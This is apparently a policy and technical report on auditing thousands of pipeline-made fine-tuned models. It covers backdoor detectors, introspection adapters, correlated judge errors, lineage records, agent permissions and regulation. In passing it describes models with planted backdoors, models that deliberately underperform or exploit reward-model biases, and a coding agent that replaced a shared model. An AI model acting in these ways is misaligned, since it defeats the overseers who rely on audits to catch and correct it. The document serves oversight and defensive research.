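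A perfect score of this kind may not carry over to other defects. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested detectors on tiny networks with four kinds of backdoor. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector based on fixed statistics scored 0.93 on the kind it suited best and 0.45 on another. A language model they trained to read weights, using only harmless faults as examples, scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four.

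In a separate test, that language model caught 94 percent of the defective networks and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. At that rate, the firm would have to review about 2,000 false alarms. The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a real product.

Other methods produce a description in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) starts with many fine-tunes of one base model whose training the researchers already know. It then trains a single adapter that makes each of them answer questions about its own training. Slightly simplified, the method looks for

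the A that minimises the average of −log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

where M is the base model's weights, Δᵢ is the change that the i-th fine-tuning made, x is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and y is the correct answer. To audit a new product, the firm would add the finished adapter A to it and ask the same questions. A refund sorter might then reply that it had learned never to send an email to staff.

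Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained such an adapter on about 600 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B and gave it to the AuditBench investigator agent. The agent found the planted behaviour in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench reports 58.0 percent for its best tool, so the real lead may be closer to one point than six. The adapter also worked on some models quite unlike its training examples, finding the harmful behaviour at least once in seven of nine models that had undergone a covert fine-tuning attack.

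The adapter was less good at explaining why a model misbehaved. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The adapter drew out 16 of the test model's 52 known behaviours but never the aim behind them, which was to raise that score.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to make the model report one anyway. For two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0 percent of answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that did not underperform deliberately. An auditor who read only one answer could easily flag a model that lacks the behaviour.

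The method is also worse at detecting defects that a whole catalogue inherits from its base model, which are the ones that could affect the most products. When two planted behaviours entered a model after the adapter's training, the adapter described them in 22 and 26 percent of answers. When they were already in the base model during that training, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent. That is still better than the original model, which never described either.

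The cost is mostly up front. If each of the 600 training models cost as much as a Pioneer Agent run, between $3.48 and $54.98, they would cost roughly $2,100 to $33,000 in total. Spread over 10,000 products, that is 21 cents to $3.30 each, plus the cost of training the adapter and asking the questions. The firm would have to repeat the work for every base model it used. The method describes changes in weights, so it doesn't apply to an agent that differs from its base model only in its instructions and tools.

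The largest tests appeared in 2026. *LoRAcles* describes language models trained on up to 100,000 LoRAs to read adapter weights directly. They could detect subtle changes from subliminal learning, which filtering the training data often misses. But they are prone to inventing behaviours, and they report only the most prominent changes.

In November, *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) addressed the shortage of training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes. The averaged model tends to show some of both behaviours, so it can serve as a new example with a combined description. The paper tested this on 4,760 fine-tunes that had each learned to be a fan of some topic, and on about 1,000 trained on ordinary language tasks. The method produced more accurate descriptions in both sets, and its advantage often grew when the test models differed from the training ones in adapter size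 or learning rate. A firm whose pipeline chooses different settings for each product would need this robustness.

The language-task test was easier than an audit for unknown defects, because descriptions of all the test tasks had appeared in training. On AuditBench's Qwen models, averaging raised the share of answers that named the planted behaviour by 4.7 points, from about 15 to 20 percent. In the hardest of the four training set-ups, the gain was only 0.36 points. These are shares of single answers, so they aren't comparable with the agent's 59 percent success rate, which was measured over runs with ten guesses each.

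A firm can't skip this training and ask a general chatbot to interpret the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a general model without special training or tools could do some of the arithmetic, but relied largely on its knowledge of public datasets to explain what a network was for. Such a model might describe a refund sorter plausibly because it knows what refund sorters usually do.

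An auditor may only need to learn roughly what a product's training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of a base model and its fine-tune on the same text. An agent given those differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than one that could only question the model. This method would expose a refund sorter that had been trained on medical records, but not one that had learned the right task badly.

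### What a panel of judges gains

A firm that doesn't trust one auditor could use three and accept the majority verdict. If each is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

For the auditor in the firm's plan, this cuts missed defects from 10 to 2.8 percent and false alarms from 1 to 0.03 percent.

Much of the gain disappears when the judges share their errors. Suppose that in a share s of cases, all three give the same verdict for the same reason, and in the rest they err independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

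s × e + (1 − s)(3e² − 2e³)

| Share of cases with a common verdict | Defects missed | False alarms among 9,990 sound models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 30% | 5.0% | 32 |
| 60% | 7.1% | 61 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

At 100 percent, the three judges the firm pays for are no more useful than one. Even at 30 percent, the panel raises about ten times as many false alarms as it would if the judges' errors were independent.

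Language models do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The 60 percent counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a value for s, but it makes an s of zero hard to believe.

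Judges can also favour work that resembles their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied models that rated their own text above text that people considered equally good. The better a model became at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled theirs. If the firm's pipeline runs on Claude, a Claude auditor may therefore be too lenient.

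It is less certain whether this leniency extends to finding hacks in logs. GLM-5.2 wrote the planted commands in HackBench and came last at finding them, but it may just have been the weakest monitor. HackBench's answer key may also contain errors shared by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which checked the planted hacks, because people looked only at the cases where the two models disagreed.

Using auditors from different developers should help somewhat. Using auditors that examine different evidence may help more, since three models that read the same incomplete log will all lack the same facts. The AuditBench results with and without Petri summaries support this, because each set-up was much better at finding a behaviour that the other often missed. The firm would do better to run such audits separately and combine their findings than to hand one auditor's report to the next, which seems to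 have narrowed the agent's search in AuditBench. If the firm acted on any single flag from three independent auditors of the kind in its plan, it would miss only 0.1 percent of defects but raise about 297 false alarms, more than with a majority vote.

### Who audits the auditor

A sceptic could argue that adding auditors never solves the problem, because each one is another model that could be defective. The argument runs as follows:

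1. The pipeline makes too many products for people to check, so a machine has to check them.
2. The machine auditor may have defects of its own.
3. Nobody should rely on its reports until something has checked the auditor.
4. Another machine would need checking in turn, and people are too few to do the job.

It would follow that no audit of a large pipeline deserves trust.

The claim that there are too few people to oversee these pipelines is the easiest to attack, because people may need to check only one auditor instead of 10,000 products. They can do this without understanding how the auditor works, by planting known defects and counting how many it catches. If a firm plants 100 defective models in its catalogue and the auditor catches 90, the auditor's catch rate for similar defects is probably between 83 and 94 percent. The firm also needs some models that people have found to be sound,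 so that it can measure false alarms.

Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the auditor finds 9 real defects while it catches 90 of the 100 planted ones, the estimated total is

9 × 100/90 = 10

so about one real defect is still in the catalogue. This doesn't require a second machine to vouch for the first, and the firm can repeat it whenever the auditor or the pipeline changes.

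The estimate is accurate only if real defects are as easy to catch as planted ones, which results on the planted models can't show. If the auditor catches only 30 percent of the real defects, the 9 it found came from a total of 30, and 21 are still in use.

The experiments suggest that such gaps can be large. AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in every training set-up, but the tools' average success rate ranged from 51.3 percent in the easiest set-up to 22.2 percent in the hardest. With Qwen models, introspection adapters identified up to 64.4 percent of new behaviours in categories they had been trained on, but only about 10 percent of AuditBench's behaviours. The statistical detector in Kabra and colleagues' test went from very good to useless when the type of backdoor changed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

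Planting more kinds of defect narrows the gap, but someone has to think of each kind first. The firm might plant refund sorters that reject valid claims or pay invalid ones, and measure a high catch rate for both. But if nobody remembers that sorters should refer hard cases to staff, the firm won't plant one that never does.

Planted defects can't show that an auditor catches every kind of defect, but measuring its catch rate for known kinds is still much better than measuring nothing. Engineers also review a random sample of unflagged products, which covers part of the gap. The sample doesn't depend on anyone's guess about which defects exist, so it can expose a kind that nobody planted. The firm can then plant that defect in the next test of its auditor.

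## Records, permissions and approval of the pipeline itself

When an auditor finds a defective refund sorter, the cause may be a teacher model that also labelled the data for 199 other products. The firm then has to find and withdraw every product with the same cause, and stop the pipeline from making more. Whether it can do this depends on the records, permissions and approval rules it set up before anything went wrong.

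### What a record must hold

Lineage is the record of what went into a product, which process made it, and which objective that process used. For one refund sorter, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Base model version 3, teacher version 17 | Finding every product with the same ancestor |
| Data | A fingerprint of the training emails, and the teacher that labelled each one | Finding products that reused the data |
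| Objective | Refund template version 6, the client's policy, the formula for the score | Finding products with the same omission |
| Tests | Test set, results, number of earlier failed attempts | Telling a sound pass from a lucky one |
| Approver | A person or a rule, the date, what the person examined | Knowing who answers for the release |
| Location | The servers that run the model | Withdrawing it |

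A model register is a database of such records. MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, gives each model a numbered version and links it to the training run that produced it.

Signing makes later changes to the record and the weights detectable. Software computes a hash, a short number that changes if the files change, and the approver signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are the ones the approver signed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that does this for models. The firm should sign the record and the weights together, so that nobody can attach a good record to different weights. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is free of defects, since a student model trained from a defective teacher can be signed too.

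Voluntary records tend to be poor. On Hugging Face, developers can leave the base-model field empty, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60 percent of the site's models have no documented parent. If that still held for the 2.9 million repositories of July 2026, over 1.7 million would lack one. Declared parents can also be wrong. In September 2024, the developer of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Outsiders then compared its weights with those of other models and found that they didn't support the claims.

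Software can fill some of the gaps in the records. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers since 2024 on signs of a model's ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging or pruning. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) covers cases where the links between models are visible but nobody recorded the type of step, such as quantization, that produced one from another. Its software predicted the type of step 31.4 percent more accurately than simpler methods. Such predictions are good enough to start a search but not to prove where a model came from.

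Other tools produce an AI bill of materials, a standard list of a model's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists from Hugging Face's metadata and left the gaps unfilled, because missing entries were part of what it measured.

Comparing weights would help the firm least with distilled student models. For these, the only dependable evidence of which teacher model was used is a record made during training.

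### Recalling one teacher's students

Suppose an auditor finds that the refund teacher labels every email about a gift as *refuse*. The firm stops the pipeline from using that teacher, searches its register for products whose entries list it, and finds the 200 refund sorters. The pipeline may have used some of the sorters' output to train other models, so the firm then searches for products whose entries list any of the sorters. Suppose it finds 30, each trained on one sorter's output. The firm repeats the search on each new batch until it finds no more products, for a total of 230.

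The search finds a second-generation model only if the register contains both the model's own link and its parent's.

| Share of links in the register | Sorters found, of 200 | Second-generation models found, of 30 | Affected models left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 30 | 0 |
| 95% | 190 | 27 | 13 |
| 40%, roughly as on Hugging Face | 80 | 5 | 145 |

The firm can avoid most of these gaps by having its deployment software reject any model without a complete, signed record.

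Withdrawal is quick for models on the firm's own servers, but slower for copies that clients run themselves. Going back to the previous version won't help if the same teacher trained it. The emails would then have to go to staff, and 1,000 a month per client would take up all the time that each client's staff have for referrals. So the firm might withdraw the sorters only for emails that mention gifts, if it is confident that the defect doesn't affect other emails.

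Perhaps only some of the students inherited the defect, but testing all 200 to find out which would cost $15,000. Rebuilding them all with a new teacher would cost at most about $11,000 at Pioneer Agent's prices, so the firm should do that and spend its testing money on the replacements. It also owes some customers a refund, and can identify them only if it kept the sorters' past decisions.

### Who may train, deploy and create agents

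Permissions can stop some defects from spreading, whereas a recall limits the damage after they have spread. In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent could replace a shared model because it could both train and deploy models. The firm could let its agents train candidate models freely but reserve deployment for a separate service that checks the record first.

Some of the necessary controls are in ordinary use, while others are mostly proposals.

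| Control | In use | Mostly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rights | AWS lets administrators allow training jobs without allowing deployment | A separate right to write or change an objective |
| Limits on spawning | Claude Code's defaults of three layers and 20 running sub-agents | A total budget that agents divide among their sub-agents |
| Expiry dates | AWS's temporary credentials, which can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours | Models that stop working unless somebody renews them |
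| Identities | Microsoft's Entra service, which can give an agent its own account | Identifiers that other companies can look up |

A limit on depth still allows many agents. If each agent creates five sub-agents, three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 of them. The cap of 20 running at once only spreads them out over time, since new ones can start as others finish. A budget for the total number of agents is a tighter limit. An orchestrator with a budget of 40 could create five sub-agents and let each create seven more, for a total of 40. No sub-agent could raise that total, because it could only pass on what its parent had given it.

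An agent with its own account has its own activity log, and an administrator can revoke its access without locking out the employee it works for. For a sub-agent that exists for two minutes, the log also needs to name the agent that created it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that would let outsiders look up information about an AI system they are dealing with.

Expiry dates would help with products that everyone has forgotten. If each of the 10,000 models needed yearly renewal, the firm would have to renew about 27 a day. Automatic renewal would keep forgotten products in use, so the firm would probably renew whole families of models after retesting some members.

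### Approving changes before they happen

US medical-device law already contains a form of advance approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the procedure, and the FDA's 2025 edition recommends a plan with the same three parts:

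1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same kind.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make a change without another review if the plan lists it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. A significant change that fails either condition will probably need a new review, and so will most changes to the plan itself. Ignoring the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

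Parts of the FDA's approach suit a pipeline well. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer has to state whether every device will get the same update or updates will differ between hospitals, much as the firm's sorters differ between clients. The FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them.

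The back-office firm could write a similar plan for its refund family. The plan might allow retraining on newer emails and adding clients under the same template. A new sorter would have to get at least 92 percent of 500 test emails right and refer at least 27 of the 30 hard cases to staff. In the earlier example, the candidate that never referred anything would fail and the other would pass.

The procedure fits less well when software picks the objective. The FDA's definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives", and changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A pipeline that writes an objective for a new task has created a new use. The firm's plan could therefore cover a 201st refund sorter, but not the first model in a 51st family. The firm could approve a list of objectives for the pipeline to choose from and have a person review anything else. This would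 slow the work when a client asked for something unusual, but a person's judgement is most valuable in those cases.

### How banks validate models

US bank supervisors rely on principles more than on formal approval. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, set the pattern, including a review of each model at least once a year. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). As a procedure, it runs roughly as follows:

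1. Developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, then build and test the model with help from its users.
2. The bank rates how much the model matters, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it.
3. Validators check its design and compare its output with real outcomes, generally before its first use.
4. The bank lists the model in an inventory and monitors it, with the amount of checking depending on the risk.

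Throughout, the model should face "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should also consider risks that arise when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, as the products in a family do.

The new guidance has limited force. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize banks merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a request for information on these kinds of AI. The request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A bank that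 wants to use the guidance for a model-building pipeline would have to extend it voluntarily.

The statement of purpose is the part most worth extending, as long as it comes from the people who will use the product and not from the pipeline. Effective challenge is harder to automate than it looks, because another model's criticism of an objective, even if it is good, has no effect unless the firm lets it block a release.

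### Who is responsible in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, supply information to companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the result. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger that the most capable models pose on a large scale). Its indicative test is whether

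compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

Training the firm's adapters takes far less compute than the threshold. Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. A base model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.4 × 10²³. A refund sorter trained from it on 5 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, a millionth of the threshold. If a regulator added up the compute for all 10,000 products, the total would still be only 1 percent of the threshold.

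Thousands of small modifications therefore escape this rule, and the European Commission intends most of them to. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their duties then cover only the modification. The threshold avoids burdening every small developer, but the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed, as the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o showed. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says its approach may change as the technology does.

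The result would be different if the base model's developer ran the pipeline. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties would continue to apply. Who holds the weights may also matter, because a firm that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service might not count as the modifier.

Rules on high-risk systems close part of the gap because they depend on a system's purpose rather than the compute used to build it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements.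 The same would apply to the firm if its catalogue included such a filter, however small the adapter, though a refund sorter probably wouldn't be high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

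Once they do, a provider will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes planned in the first assessment are exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A pipeline's owner would have a reason to define it broadly, since that would exempt more changes. Assessors would therefore need to ask the owner to specify the planned changes and pass marks.

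The law is least clear when nobody chose the system's purpose. CERRE describes a general assistant that has access to a company's systems and starts doing high-risk work, although no one deployed it for that. The rule on changed purposes assumes a deliberate choice, and CERRE says further guidance may be needed on who is responsible. A pipeline that turns a vague request into a system for ranking employees would raise a similar problem.

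### Bad products from an approved process

Approving a process doesn't guarantee its products. Under the refund plan, a sorter passes if it refers at least 27 of the 30 hard cases in the test. A sorter that really refers only 80 percent of hard cases has a 12 percent chance of passing. If the pipeline makes ten such sorters and tests each on fresh emails, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one will pass. The plan would have to limit the number of attempts, and the record would have to include the failures.

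A change can also pass every test and still do harm elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate. But a "high-risk" rating now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification.

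The objection is a good reason not to rely on approval alone. The firm still needs to sample finished products and monitor them after release. It could also make approval conditional, so that it lapses if a teacher changes, too many products fail their tests, or a system that uses the product's output changes. But without approval of the process, the firm would have to find the same fault separately in each product, and the next run would produce it again.

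### When sign-off becomes a formality

If a person must approve every release, high volume makes careful approval very difficult. An employee who signs off 400 products in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

People are also bad at spotting rare problems. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Defects in the firm's catalogue are ten times rarer than that. But Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that this effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that haste caused many of the misses.

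Reviewers also tend to follow a machine's recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent and 45 percent correctly. The doctors who reviewed the US health-care algorithm's choices likewise corrected little of its racial bias.

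None of these people were reviewing objectives for AI models, so the exact rates may not carry over. But a reviewer who sees a high score, a green tick and an "approve" button is in a similar position to the radiologists, and has less time and usually less expertise.

The same reviewer would be more useful reviewing fewer things in more depth. Signing off all 10,000 products at 72 seconds each takes 200 hours. In that time, the reviewer could give each of the 50 families four hours, enough to read the template, talk to a client, and try some difficult cases. The reviewer should write down what the product is for before seeing the pipeline's objective or its score, so that seeing them first doesn't bias the comparison.

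The firm can test its reviewers the same way it tests its automated auditors, by occasionally giving them templates with known faults. If the reviewers approve most of these, the firm should stop counting their approval as a check.
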